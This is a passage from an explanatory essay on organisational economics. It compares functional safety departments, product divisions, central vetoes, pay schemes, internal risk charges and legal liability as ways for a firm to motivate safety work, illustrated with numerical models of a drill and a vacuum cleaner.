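When risk is very expensive, the owner can offer only weak incentives, and she gains most from them where the work is most valuable. She therefore gains more by giving them to a head of safety, whose work helps both products, than to a head of the drill, who has one valuable task and one ordinary one. But noise also weakens all incentives, so the difference in profit between the two structures shrinks as X becomes very large. It also shrinks as X approaches zero, because both structures then come close to the best attainable result.

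Correlation between products' profits favours product divisions. If ρ = 0.5 and X = 2, the threshold rises from 0.70 to about 0.84. But products whose profits move together may also be the most likely to share parts, and so to have large safety spillovers. It is therefore hard to say which effect would dominate.

When one function is more valuable than the other, effort competition hurts the functional organisation and can eliminate its advantage. With θ = 0.8, X = 2 and uncorrelated errors, the functional organisation falls behind once δ exceeds about 0.17. At δ = 0.5, it earns 1.29 and its safety effort is 0.62 per product, compared with 1.47 and 0.75 for the product-based organisation.

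This qualification is serious because δ = 0.17 is mild interference between tasks, and senior managers have limited time. The argument is more convincing for a safety department that can delegate much of its work than for one whose head must examine every product herself.

### Features that harm other products

A feature can also harm other products. For example, a new fast-charging mode for the drill might wear out a charger that customers also use for the vacuum cleaner. The paper does not allow for such negative spillovers, but letting ξ be negative adds them to the model without changing any of its formulas.

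With θ = 0.8, ξ = −0.5 and the other values unchanged from the first table, the functional organisation earns 2.03 and the product-based organisation earns 1.68. The functional organisation's lead grows from 0.06 to 0.35, and the spillover at which it overtakes the product-based organisation falls from about 0.70 to about 0.34.

A stake in the vacuum cleaner's profit now both rewards the head of the drill for safety work and penalises her for harmful features. But every increase in that stake exposes her to more risk, and she still needs a slope of 0.55 on her own product. In the functional organisation, the owner can leave the head of safety's contract unchanged and give the head of features a slope of only 0.11.

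The head of features then does very little. Her effort is 0.06 on each product, compared with 0.37 under product heads and 0.5 if the owner could set it directly. Nearly all of the functional organisation's surplus comes from safety. In the model, every unit of features work does the same damage, so the owner has no way to discourage only the features that cause harm. In a real firm, some features are harmless, and weak incentives would hold those back too.

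### Profit figures that misstate what work is worth

So far, the profit figures have been noisy but right on average. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, examines what happens when they systematically overstate the value of some work. His example is a sales force with two customers and two tasks, selling and customer care. The firm can measure sales to each customer, but not how much either task contributed. Under what he calls individual accountability, each worker does both tasks for one customer, as in product divisions. Under teams, one worker sells to both customers and the other looks after both, as in functional departments.

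Suppose that both tasks are worth the same to the firm, but one of them shows up k times as strongly in measured sales. If workers do not mind risk, teams earn more than individual accountability by

(k − 1)²/(1 + k²).

At k = 3 this is 0.4, compared with a best attainable surplus of 2. A worker who does both tasks has the same slope for each, so any slope that gives her the right incentive to sell gives her the wrong incentive to look after customers. When different workers do the two tasks, the owner can correct the figures by setting a slope of 1 for the undercounted task and ⅓ for the overcounted one.

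This result is stronger than the one for incentive flexibility in the Besanko model, where both structures do equally well without risk (and with δ = 0). Risk is still a disadvantage for teams, because each worker's pay depends on two noisy figures. Corts proves that for any given level of risk aversion, teams do better if the distortion is severe enough, and that for any given distortion, individual accountability does better if workers are risk-averse enough. With his risk and noise parameters both set to 1, the formulas give a crossover at about k = 3.5.

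Safety work seems likely to be the undercounted task if its main result is preventing accidents. If so, Corts's argument favours functional departments even without spillovers between products. But this requires the firm to know roughly how large the distortion is and to be willing to pay its head of safety more than its head of features for each unit of measured improvement. Safety work must also have some effect on the measure, since otherwise no rate of pay can correct the distortion.

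Corts also shows that, if risk is not a concern, a firm can reach the best outcome when two conditions hold for each manager. She must usually have at least as many performance measures as tasks, and no two of her tasks can affect those measures in the same proportions. This explains how product heads behave in the Besanko model. When spillovers are equal, safety and features affect the two profit figures in the same proportions, so two slopes separate them no better than one. When only safety spills over, the proportions differ and the second slope helps.

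Corts's results partly conflict with the earlier advice of Holmström and Milgrom, who would give all the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone on a flat salary. Corts finds that when one customer's sales are measured precisely and the other's very poorly, it can be better to split the well-measured tasks between the two workers. They differ largely because Holmström and Milgrom assume that people on a flat salary still do some work, while Corts assumes that they do none. A head of safety who is professionally committed to her job fits Holmström and Milgrom's assumption better.

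In the Besanko model, spillovers weaken the case for organising by product line. Corts's article may mislead readers on this point, because in one sentence he describes the model as showing that spillovers lead a firm to organise by product line.

### A structure that discourages expensive projects

Berkovitch and colleagues make a different argument for functional departments, in which the departments' weakness becomes useful. In their model, a manager proposes projects to a board, and two agents carry out the ones it approves. The manager prefers expensive projects, perhaps because they are more prestigious. Cheap projects would serve the firm better, but he finds them only with probability α, and the board cannot tell whether he found none or hid the ones he found.

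Functional departments are worse at carrying out projects. The agents in this model don't mind risk, but they cannot pay the firm for their jobs. That rules out the negative fixed pay that solved the team problem in the Besanko model, so functional agents put in less effort. Without economies of scale or scope, a project brings in half as much as it would under a divisional structure.

Suppose a project brings in 100 under product divisions and 50 under functional departments, before investment costs of zero for a cheap project and 80 for an expensive one. With product divisions, an expensive project makes a profit of 20, so the board will approve it and the manager will propose it even if he has found a cheap one. With functional departments, the same project would lose 30. The manager knows the board would refuse it, so he proposes a cheap project if he has one. If α is the probability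 that he has one, the firm expects to earn 50α, which is more than the 20 it earns with product divisions when α is above 0.4.

The argument works only if expensive projects cost between 50 and 100. Below 50, the board approves them under both structures, and above 100, it rejects them under both. Product divisions are better in either case.

As evidence, Berkovitch and colleagues cite Segelod's study of Swedish firms. Segelod found that pharmaceutical companies, which spent about 15–20% of sales revenue on research and development, often had a functional or partly functional structure. Engineering companies and forest groups, which invested less, mostly had divisions. The pattern fits the model, but it would also fit a simple explanation based on economies of scale in research.

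A manager might favour risky products for the same reasons he favours expensive ones. Functional departments would then discourage some risky products, but only if the board expected the firm to pay for the risk. They would also discourage some good projects, because the structure lowers the return on every project.

Berkovitch and colleagues also let one task matter more than the other. Product divisions remain better at carrying out projects however large the difference. This is consistent with Besanko and colleagues, because work on one project has no effect on the other in the Berkovitch model. The Besanko model gives the same ranking when there are no spillovers or correlated errors.

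### What happens inside the departments

The Besanko model leaves out how to motivate the people who work for the two senior managers. More recent theory suggests that grouping similar people together makes them harder to motivate. Glover and Kim (2021) compare specialised teams, whose members can largely replace one another, with diverse teams, in which each person's work makes the others' more valuable. They find that diverse teams are inherently better at getting members to encourage one another to work.

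The later paper *Functional vs. Cross-Functional Teams and the Role of Productive Heterogeneity* adds the danger of collusion. Columbia Business School's summary of this research by Glover and Kim describes auditors with similar skills who take turns shirking from one audit to the next. Two battery testers in a safety department could do the same. A tester and a motor designer working together on the drill would find it harder, because neither could easily cover for the other. In the model, collusion does not arise in cross-functional teams.

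Firms can limit collusion in functional teams by paying members unequally. Steeper incentives for the more productive member make it less attractive for her to take her turn at shirking, which reduces what the pair can gain by colluding. Some difference in ability can therefore help a functional team, particularly when its members are close substitutes and care a lot about future rewards. This assumes that the firm can measure the team's output well enough to reward it.

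Splitting tasks among people may also affect what they tell their superiors. The abstract of *Optimal Job Design and Information Elicitation* describes a firm that relies on its workers for local information but disagrees with them about how to use it. Giving one worker every task in a job provides a better incentive to work, but dividing the tasks among a group makes it easier for the firm to obtain the workers' information. This could favour separate heads of safety and features when the owner has to decide whether a product is ready to sell.

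### Evidence from car makers

The car industry provides some evidence against purely functional departments. *Coordination, Specialization, and Incentives in Product Development Organization* (Itoh, 1992) reviews research by Clark and Fujimoto on product development at American, European and Japanese carmakers. In the traditional functional structure, engineers were fairly specialised and nobody was responsible for the whole car. Projects did better on speed, productivity and product quality under a "heavyweight" product manager, who worked directly with engineers from every function and ranked at least as high as the functional heads.

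Itoh's explanation depends on the parts of a car having to fit together. Work on one part makes work on the others more valuable, which also makes it hard to measure each person's contribution. The profit equations in the Besanko model add the tasks up, so they leave out this interaction. Where a safety feature depends heavily on the rest of the design, the model probably makes separate departments look better than they are.

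The car makers had not abolished their functional departments, however. Engineers under a heavyweight product manager still worked in their functional areas, and the manager had no formal authority over them. Clark and Fujimoto also describe a fourth arrangement, in which engineers leave their departments and work full-time for the product manager, but no manufacturer in the study had adopted it. Their results therefore support adding a strong product manager to a functional organisation more than replacing functional departments with divisions. The researchers also did not control for project size when they compared performance, and the better projects tended to be smaller.

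## The case for a separate safety unit with authority over products

Few large firms are organised purely by function or purely by product. *Organizing for Synergies* (Dessein, Garicano and Gertner, 2010) describes them as hybrids, in which business units run most activities and company-wide units run the rest. One of its examples is Procter & Gamble, which centralised product development, accounting and finance but left sales, distribution, manufacturing and procurement to regional units. A common proposal for safety follows the same pattern. The drill and the vacuum cleaner keep their own managers, but a central safety unit can set rules for both products and stop either from going on sale.

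### Advice, standards, vetoes and budgets

A safety unit can have several kinds of power. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) defines a decision right as the right to pick a decision from an allowed set. A safety unit that only gives advice has no such right over products. For example, it might test a drill's battery and report the result, but the head of the drill division decides what to do. A unit that sets standards narrows the set she can choose from, for example to batteries that pass a certain heat test. A veto lets the unit refuse a particular drill. Control of the safety budget lets it decide how much testing each product gets, but not what the divisions sell.

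These powers also apply at different times. A standard takes effect before anyone designs the drill, so complying with it is fairly cheap, but the unit has to write it without knowing what the engineers will design. The unit can base a veto on everything the firm has learned about the finished drill, but by then a redesign is expensive and the firm may have announced a launch date.

Product heads can ignore advice. Dessein and colleagues describe how Jacobs Suchard, a European coffee and confectionery company, tried to bring its national businesses closer together in the late 1980s. It planned to cut its plants from nineteen to six primary ones and took manufacturing away from the general managers, which appears to have caused considerable conflict. For marketing, it appointed "global brand sponsors", who could only suggest common brands and packaging, and the general managers seem to have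 ignored many of their suggestions. Dessein and colleagues do not claim to know whether either change was a good decision.

A new unit may also achieve little if everyone else's incentives stay the same. After the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, the FBI created a separate division for counterterrorism and counterintelligence. According to Dessein and colleagues, the FBI did not change its field offices' authority or the career incentives in them, and the offices still gained very little from one another's work.

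### Why a central head imposes too many standards

Dessein and colleagues model a firm with two products, each with its own marketing manager, and one manager who runs manufacturing for both. The manufacturing manager can impose a common design, which saves money but makes each product less suited to its customers. The same reasoning applies to a head of safety who can make the drill and the vacuum cleaner use one battery and one set of tests.

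Let k be the firm's gain from the common battery, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and K. The battery also costs the drill Δ₁ in sales and the vacuum cleaner Δ₂. Imposing it is worthwhile when

k > Δ₁ + Δ₂.

Nobody knows these figures when the owner sets pay. She also cannot write a contract about the decision itself, because an outsider could not tell how far the engineers had brought the two designs together.

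The head of safety receives a share α of the gain and a share γ of both products' revenues, so she imposes the battery when

αk > γ(Δ₁ + Δ₂).

She imposes the battery only if the gain exceeds A times the lost sales, where A = γ/α. When A = 1, she makes the decision the owner would make. When A = 0, she ignores the lost sales and always imposes the battery.

The owner could set A to 1, but she also needs α to motivate the head of safety's ordinary work, such as running tests efficiently. Matching a large α with an equally large γ would expose the head of safety to all the luck in both products' sales. Dessein and colleagues show that the best contract always sets A between 0 and 1. The head of safety then imposes standards too often and works less hard than she would if her pay did not also have to guide her decision whether to impose them.

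Suppose, for example, that K = 10 and that the battery costs each product either nothing or 4.5, with equal probability. Managers have a risk aversion of 1, both performance measures have an error variance of 10, and v² = 10, where v is how much a unit of ordinary effort adds to profit. The paper's formulas then give a best A of about 0.42. If the battery hurts only the drill, the head of safety imposes it whenever the gain exceeds about 1.9, but the firm makes money only if the gain exceeds 4.5.

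A firm may have more common standards than is best for its owner but still fewer than is best for the public. If using a common battery also prevents harm to people outside the firm, k is lower than the full benefit.

### Why product heads exaggerate their costs

The head of the drill division has the opposite bias. If her pay depends only on the drill's revenue, the common battery can lower her pay but never raise it. She may also be the only person who knows how much it would reduce the drill's sales. If she claims a large loss, the head of safety will need to see a larger gain before imposing the battery.

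To make her honest, the owner can give her a share ζ of the gain from standardising, alongside her share β of the drill's revenue. If a product's cost is either Δ_L or Δ_H with equal probability, she reports a low cost truthfully when

(ζ/β) × A ≥ 2Δ_L / (Δ_H + Δ_L).

With a low cost of 1 and a high cost of 4, the right-hand side is 0.4. If A is 0.5, her share of the gain must therefore be at least 80% of her share of the drill's revenue. Giving her this share of the gain exposes her to more risk, so the owner also has to weaken her incentive to sell drills.

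Alternatively, the owner can accept that the reports are worthless and let the head of safety decide based on average costs. Dessein and colleagues find that securing honest reports is more likely to be worthwhile when local costs vary a lot, and less likely when standardising brings large gains or motivating managers matters more.

In this version of the model, the head of safety makes the decision herself, so she has nobody to mislead. If the product heads had to approve the battery and only she knew k, she would have a similar reason to exaggerate the gain. Dessein and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the product heads also know k.

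### When products should be able to refuse

If the head of safety can instead only propose the common battery, each product head can refuse it. A product head paid only on her own product's results agrees only when she loses nothing by it. The firm then misses some good standards, such as one that gains 9 and costs the drill 4.5. But the head of safety can no longer impose bad standards, so the owner can base the safety head's pay on her own results alone and make it rise faster with those results.

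The table continues the numerical example. It shows the value of the decisions and of the head of safety's ordinary work, after subtracting the costs of effort and risk. It leaves out the product heads' work, which adds the same amount under both arrangements.

| Who controls the decision | Ordinary effort adds little (v² = 1) | Ordinary effort adds more (v² = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | 2.07 | 6.10 |
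| Each product can refuse | 1.34 | 6.25 |

Even in the right-hand column, the head of safety makes better decisions about the battery, worth 1.50 against 1.25. But the firm earns more when product units can refuse, because her stronger incentives raise the value of her other work from 4.60 to 5.00.

Dessein and colleagues find that central control does better when standards bring large gains, local costs are low on average and motivation matters less. It also does better when measures of the central unit's work are noisy or measures of the products' results are precise. Product control does better when local costs vary widely, or when a standard tends to hurt all products or none.

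Dessein and colleagues advise merging firms to centralise activities whose output is hard to measure, such as research or human resources. Safety fits this description. They assume that the firm has some measure of each activity's output. If that measure is poor, the head of the central unit would have weak incentives under any structure, so the firm loses little by weakening them further. In the model of Besanko and colleagues, by contrast, measurement problems count against functional departments.

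Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek find that decentralisation can outperform centralisation even when coordination matters far more than adapting to local conditions. A strong need for common standards therefore does not settle whether a separate safety unit should have authority over products. In their model, managers' biases are fixed regardless of how they are paid.

### Why one person should not argue both sides

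A separate safety unit may also help the owner get better evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why an organisation might ask different people to argue for different causes, as courts do with prosecutors and defence lawyers. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) set out and extend the model in *Sequential Advocacy*.

Suppose the owner can postpone the drill's launch, bring it forward or keep the planned date. Evidence of a fire hazard favours postponing it, and evidence of strong demand favours bringing it forward. If she sees both or neither, she keeps the date. She cannot write a contract that depends on the evidence, so pay can depend only on her decision.

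If one person investigates both a product's hazards and the demand for it, evidence on one question can cancel evidence on the other. An investigator who has found a hazard would rather not find strong demand as well, because the owner would then keep the launch date, just as if the investigator had found nothing.

Let each investigation cost the investigator c and succeed with probability x, and let him earn w if the date changes. If he investigates one question, the date changes with probability x. If he investigates both, it changes with probability 2x(1 − x). The second investigation is worth his while only if

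x(1 − 2x)w ≥ c.

At x = 0.25, the reward has to be 8c, so his expected pay is 3c for work that costs him 2c. If x is 0.5 or more, no reward will make him investigate both questions.

With two advocates, the owner pays one only if she postpones the launch and the other only if she brings it forward. Each wins with probability x(1 − x), so at x = 0.25 a reward of 5.33c is enough. The owner expects to pay 2c in total, which just covers the cost of the work. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends this model, concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues for one side.

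Beniers and colleagues add that if both advocates search at the same time and one of them finds a hazard early, the other can no longer get the launch brought forward. To keep her searching, the owner also has to reward her for preserving the planned date, which means paying more than the work costs. The owner can avoid this by letting the head of the drill make her case first and then asking the safety unit to look for problems, with a reward that depends on what the first search found. In many European governments, spending ministries similarly make budget proposals first and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. But searching in turn takes longer or, if time is short, produces less evidence.

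This argument supports giving someone the job of finding hazards and the chance to make their case to the owner. It does not show that this person should have a veto, because the owner makes the decision in the model. It also assumes that advocates cannot forge or hide evidence.

### Hopkins on reporting lines

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. In *Organising for Safety* (2019), he argues that decentralised structures let profit and production take precedence over safety. He thinks the educational campaigns that companies often use to improve their safety culture seldom work, because culture comes mainly from structure. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019) calls this a radical departure from his earlier books on organisational culture.

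If an engineer who tests batteries reports to the head of the drill division, she decides his salary, promotion and team size, and her own pay depends on the drill's profit. He knows a delay would be unwelcome even if she never orders him to overlook a fault. If he reports to a head of safety outside the division, someone else decides about his career, and bad news can reach the chief executive without going through the division head, whom it embarrasses. Safety Solutions, a trade publication, quotes Hopkins as saying that a firm should have a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the power to impose the firm's way of working.

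Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, support the argument with three situations at an oil and gas company in which decentralisation contributed to bad outcomes. They recommend a more centralised safety structure with greater independence from business pressure. Hopkins has also written about major accidents, including the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Cases like these can show how a structure contributed to a failure, but not how often this happens, because decentralised firms that avoid accidents are studied much less.

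A safety unit can have independence without authority, or the reverse. An engineer who reports outside the product unit can speak freely, but if his role is only advisory, the product head can still overrule him. A safety officer with a veto may hesitate to use it if the product head controls her career.

### The case for keeping safety inside product teams

A separate safety unit often learns about problems late. In the first month, the drill's engineers may decide where the battery sits, and show the safety unit the design only in the tenth. By then, moving the battery may require new moulds and make the firm miss a season. A safety engineer on the product team could have objected when the change only required redrawing a plan.

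The unit also knows less about each product. Its head depends on reports from the drill's engineers, whose managers have reasons to slant those reports. If she has to review fifty products, she will approve many she does not fully understand, whatever her formal powers. And engineers who expect her to overrule them have less reason to study a problem closely. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) discusses both misplaced authority and poor communication as sources of failure. A central veto may correct misplaced authority but make communication worse.

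The safety unit may also lose nothing by blocking a product. Suppose a new drill would earn 50 before accidents and has a 1% chance of causing a fire that costs the firm 1,000. The expected cost of a fire is 10, so the firm would gain 40 by selling the drill. If the head of safety loses pay after a fire but gains none from sales, she does better by refusing, even if the chance of a fire is one in a million. At a 1% chance, refusing would be right for society if a fire also did 5,000 of damage to neighbours that the firm would not pay for, since that adds 50 to the expected harm, more than the firm's gain of 40. But her pay gives her the same reason to refuse whether or not a fire would harm neighbours.

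Finally, product teams may start to treat safety as the safety unit's job. Suppose preventing a fault costs the drill division 50, while a fault that reaches customers costs it 100. The safety unit catches 80% of such faults before launch, and each one it catches costs 60 to repair. Leaving the fault in the design therefore costs the firm 68 on average, more than the 50 needed to prevent it. But if the safety unit pays for repairs, the division expects to lose only 20, so it leaves the fault for the unit to find. Without a safety unit, the division would have prevented the fault to avoid losing 100.

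Firms can reduce some of these problems by placing safety engineers in product teams but having them report to the central unit. The engineers then see designs early and learn the details, although working with the same colleagues every day may weaken their independence. The objections apply most to a unit whose main power is a veto just before launch, and less to one that sets standards early, especially if that unit shares the cost of delays and product teams pay for their own repairs.

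### When a third or fourth manager pays

A firm with a central head of safety and separate product heads needs at least three managers, one more than in the main comparison by Besanko and colleagues. Their formulas can also rank larger firms, such as the firm with a manager for each task and the hybrid that splits only the vacuum cleaner's tasks between two people.

Suppose that, in the kind of firm the hybrid is meant for, a unit of effort adds 2 on each drill task, 3 on the vacuum cleaner's safety and 1 on its features, with no spillovers, correlation or effort competition and rσ² = 2. By the paper's formulas, a structure with two product heads earns 7.37 and the hybrid earns 7.05. Splitting the vacuum cleaner's tasks between two people lets the owner set a separate slope for each, but both then bear the risk of the same profit figure. In this example, the hybrid needs some effort competition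 to earn the most. When effort competition is δ = 0.15, the hybrid earns 6.55, compared with 6.53 for two product heads and 6.52 for four managers.

Safety spillovers favour a different three-manager firm, in which one head of safety covers both products and each product has its own features manager. The paper does not analyse this arrangement, but its formulas can be applied to it. The table uses β = γ = 1, θ = 0.8, ξ = ρ = 0 and rσ² = 2, with no cost for hiring extra managers.

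| Effort competition δ | Two product heads | Two functional heads | One head of safety, two features managers | One manager per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.27 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | 2.01 | 2.04 | 2.09 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.72 | 1.79 |

When spillovers are large, the owner does better with one manager handling both safety tasks, unless the tasks interfere with each other a lot (δ above about 0.25). The same two slopes give the head of safety a reason to work on both products. If each product had its own safety manager, both managers would need a stake in both profits, and the owner would have to compensate two people for the risk. Besanko and colleagues say that four managers do better than two functional heads whenever there is any effort competition. This is true without spillovers but not when they are large.

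The gains from extra managers are small. At δ = 0.1, the three-manager firm earns 0.05 more than the best two-manager firm, so a modest salary for the third manager would cancel the gain. Besanko and colleagues make the same point about the four-manager firm, because people usually have to give up other jobs to join. These calculations don't cover standards or vetoes, because managers in their model choose only how hard to work.

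### Who decides, who knows and who bears the cost

The last column refers to the cost of a delay or redesign, on the assumption that each product head's pay depends mainly on her own product.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who knows | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product heads run safety | Product head | Product head, but she may miss hazards in other products | Product head |
| Central unit advises | Product head | Product head knows the design, and the unit knows hazards common to several products | Product head |
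| Central unit sets standards | Unit sets the limits, and product head chooses within them | Unit knows the general hazard, and product head knows the local cost | Product head, and the unit if its pay depends on sales |
| Central unit can veto a launch | Unit | Mostly product head, on whose reports the unit relies | Product head, and the unit if its pay depends on sales |
| Central unit controls the safety budget | Unit decides on testing, and product head decides on design and launch | Unit knows the test results, and product head knows what a delay would cost | Unit pays for tests, and product head pays for delays |
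| Two functional heads | Each head within her function, and the owner when they disagree | Each head knows her own function | Both heads, because their pay depends on both products |

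## The case that pay, internal charges and liability matter more than structure

Each of the structures compared so far changes what a manager is responsible for. A firm can also keep its structure and change what it pays or charges her for, and the law can change what an accident costs the firm. The argument here is that these tools matter more than structure. The model of Besanko and colleagues gives this some support. Leaving aside effort competition, it finds that without noise or risk aversion, the right pay achieves the same result under a functional or a product-based structure.

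### Pay tied to the whole firm

The simplest alternative is to pay everyone from the firm's total profit. An engineer who works on the drill then gains when her battery test protects the vacuum cleaner, whichever unit she works in. But if many people share the profit, she gains very little. Suppose that 1,000 employees own the firm equally and that a week of extra testing would save it $100,000. The engineer's share would be $100. If she would want $1,000 for the extra work, she won't do it, even though it would save the firm far more than that.

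Economists call this free-riding, and it is the team problem described earlier. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that free-riding gives firms with an outside owner an advantage over partnerships. Each partner will work as hard as the team would like only if she receives the full value of what she adds, so a firm with two partners would have to pay out every extra dollar twice. An outside owner avoids this problem because she doesn't have to pay out exactly what the team earns. For example, she can promise everyone a bonus if profit reaches the level that full effort would produce, and keep the money if it falls short. Anyone who shirks then risks losing her whole bonus. Partners would struggle to make the same threat because after a bad year they would want to share the money among themselves.

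Such a contract is harsh when profit also depends on luck, since one poor season could cost 1,000 people their bonuses. Rasmusen (1987) notes in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that Holmström's solution does not generally produce the best effort from risk-averse workers. He finds that, among contracts that pay out everything the team earns, the most widely effective is a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one after a poor result.

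### A charge for the risk to other products

Suppose the head of the drill division can launch a new model now or wait. Launching now carries a 2% chance of a failure that would cost the drill $50 million and the firm's other products $450 million. The firm's expected loss is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million, but only $1 million of this falls on the drill. If launching now adds $6 million to the drill's profit before counting any failure, the drill gains $5 million on average while the firm as a whole loses $4 million.

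The firm can charge her product the other $9 million when she launches. The risk then costs her product the full $10 million, so she waits. Unlike a stake in the other products' profits, the charge is a known sum and does not make her pay depend on luck in their sales.

Even a tiny share of the whole firm's profit could also change this decision. If her only variable pay were 0.1% of that profit, she would expect to lose $4,000 by launching. This is too little to make her work much harder, but it could be enough to make her wait, because waiting takes hardly any effort. If she also receives 1% of the drill's profit, however, she will launch unless her share of the firm's profit is above 1.25%.

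The size of the charge depends on someone's estimate of the risk, which in this example is truly 2%. The head of the drill division probably knows the battery best, but if she can persuade the firm that the risk is only 0.5%, the charge drops to $2.25 million and she launches. A central safety unit knows less about the drill and may be too cautious. If it put the risk at 5%, the charge would be $22.5 million, enough to stop a launch that adds $20 million and would be well worth the true risk.

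The firm could avoid the estimate by billing the drill division $450 million after a failure. But the division's head can probably lose no more than her bonus and her job, so most of the bill would have no effect on her.

The charge also has to fall when she reduces the risk. Suppose a $3 million test would halve the chance of failure, saving the firm $5 million on average. If the charge stays at $9 million, the test saves her product only $0.5 million, so she skips it. If the charge falls to $4.5 million, her product saves the full $5 million, so she runs the test.

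Insurers face the same problem when they set premiums. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that premiums encourage precautions an insurer can easily check, such as installing a safety device, but not those it cannot assess, such as training a nuclear utility's operators well. An internal charge would probably have the same weakness and reward visible equipment more reliably than careful work.

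### Bonuses and promotions based on judgement

Owners can also reward work that no formula captures. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes several formulas that went wrong. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. At Heinz, division managers earned bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, and they delivered steady growth by shifting shipment dates and prepaying for services.

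An ideal performance measure would cover everything a person adds to the firm's value, including her effect on other units. Accounts rarely show this, but a well-placed superior may be able to judge it. An owner who learns that the drill's battery test prevented a fault in the vacuum cleaner can reward the head of the drill division, even if no contract mentions the test. The owner can also reduce a bonus that someone earned by skipping tests.

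No court can enforce a promise like this, so the owner may be tempted to call good work poor and keep the money. In the model of Baker and colleagues, staff whom the firm cheats once never trust such promises again. The largest bonus b that they can believe in satisfies

b ≤ (V − V₀)/i,

where V is the firm's expected yearly profit while staff trust it, V₀ is its profit after it breaks its word, and i is its discount rate, which measures how much less it values next year's profit than this year's. In one of the paper's numerical examples, without any formula pay, a bonus equal to the full value of good work is credible at a discount rate of 5%. At 7%, the largest credible bonus is 89% of that value, and at 10% no bonus is credible.

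These promises therefore become less reliable when a firm's prospects get worse. Baker and colleagues give the example of IBM, which pressed staff to take early retirement after several years of declining profitability. Employees stopped believing in its policy of lifetime employment, and the company then relied more on explicit measures of each business unit's results. A safety engineer may likewise be least able to rely on the promise of a fair bonus when the firm is short of money, which is also when managers are most tempted to cut testing.

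A better pay formula can make discretionary bonuses impossible if it works well by itself, because the owner then has less to lose by breaking her promise to pay them. If the formula would not be profitable by itself, adding it can make the employment relationship more valuable and allow larger discretionary bonuses. Workers at Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, earned about half their pay by the piece and the rest as a year-end bonus based on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation.

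Judgement also becomes harder as a firm grows. Baker and colleagues discuss a teaching case about a composite law firm whose founders once divided the profits at their own discretion. As the firm expanded into new areas of law, partners lost confidence in the founders' judgements and demanded objective criteria. The owner of a firm with fifty products has many more spillovers to reward than the owner of a firm with two, but sees a smaller part of what happens.

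Firms can promise promotions more credibly, because promoting an able manager is often profitable in itself. But the firm will then promote people for what they can contribute in the next job, and skill at preventing battery fires may matter little if that job is mainly about sales.

### Staff who share the firm's mission

Some people need less reward because they care about the work. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an employee who chooses her effort, e, which is also the probability that her project succeeds. Her cost of effort is e²/2. Success is worth v to the employer and m to the employee for its own sake. If m is less than v and she has no attractive alternative job, the employer's best bonus for success is (v − m)/2, and she then chooses an effort of (v + m)/2.

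With v = 0.6, an employee who cares only about money receives a bonus of 0.3 and exerts effort of 0.3. If m is 0.2, the bonus falls to 0.2 but her effort rises to 0.4. If m is at least v, the employer pays no bonus. A head of safety who cares about preventing fires in any product might therefore protect the vacuum cleaner without a stake in its profit.

In the model, however, m also depends on the employer. Besley and Ghatak assume that nobody gets this satisfaction from working for a purely profit-seeking employer, which always has to pay a bonus. This seems too strict for safety engineers, many of whom would want to prevent fires wherever they worked. Still, a firm that relies on its staff's commitment could lose much of their effort if new leaders seem not to share it. Besley and Ghatak warn that public bureaucracies can lose motivation this way when politicians impose new policies. They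 add that staff closely matched to a mission may resist change, which in a safety department could mean defending an outdated test.

### Liability for harm outside the firm

Under any structure, a profit-seeking owner and the managers she pays have no financial reason to consider harm to outsiders that costs the firm nothing. The owner will not include this harm in an internal charge either, because that would stop launches that make her money. Committed staff may still care about outsiders, such as a neighbour whose flat burns down.

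Liability makes the firm pay for harm to outsiders. Suppose a failed launch would also do $2 billion of damage to outsiders, an expected harm of $40 million. If the firm pays none of it and launching now adds $20 million, the head of the drill division will launch even with the correct internal charge of $9 million. If the firm has to pay all of it, the correct charge rises to $49 million and she will wait.

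Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give several reasons for making firms liable for what their employees do. Employees often cannot pay for the harm they cause, and a firm can often identify and punish a wrongdoer more cheaply than the state can. If the firm pays for all the harm, its prices reflect that harm, so customers buy fewer dangerous products. The article is mainly about crimes and other deliberate wrongs, but they say that their basic conclusions also apply to accidents under strict liability (liability regardless of how careful someone was).

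The penalty has to account for undetected cases. If a wrong does harm of 100 and the authorities detect one case in ten, the penalty should be 1,000. But a penalty set this way can discourage a firm from investigating itself. If an internal inquiry would raise the chance of detection to one in two, the expected penalty for a past wrong would rise from 100 to 500. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour high penalties, with reductions for firms that monitor, investigate and report. In this example, the reduced penalty would be 200, which keeps the expected penalty at 100.

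*Organizational Misconduct*, a law article, argues that courts and agencies cannot tell whether a firm's compliance structures work. Firms then have a reason to set up cosmetic ones, which reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. A safety department could be cosmetic in the same way, because a court can easily see that it exists but not whether product heads listen to it.

A firm's liability also has to affect the people who make its decisions. Arlen and Kraakman note that managers of publicly traded companies bear much of the cost of prevention but do not directly bear the firm's expected liability. Steinbuch (2006–2007), in *The Executive Internalization Approach to High Risk Corporate Behavior*, argues that holding only the company liable is inefficient when it intentionally or recklessly sells excessively risky products. If the law holds only the company liable, the owner has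 to pass the cost on to managers through pay, internal charges or the threat of dismissal.

### When damages exceed the firm's assets

A firm cannot pay more in damages than it has. Shavell calls someone who cannot pay in full "judgment proof", and gives the example of a person with assets of $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. The accident costs this person no more than one that does $30,000 of harm. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on making it safe.

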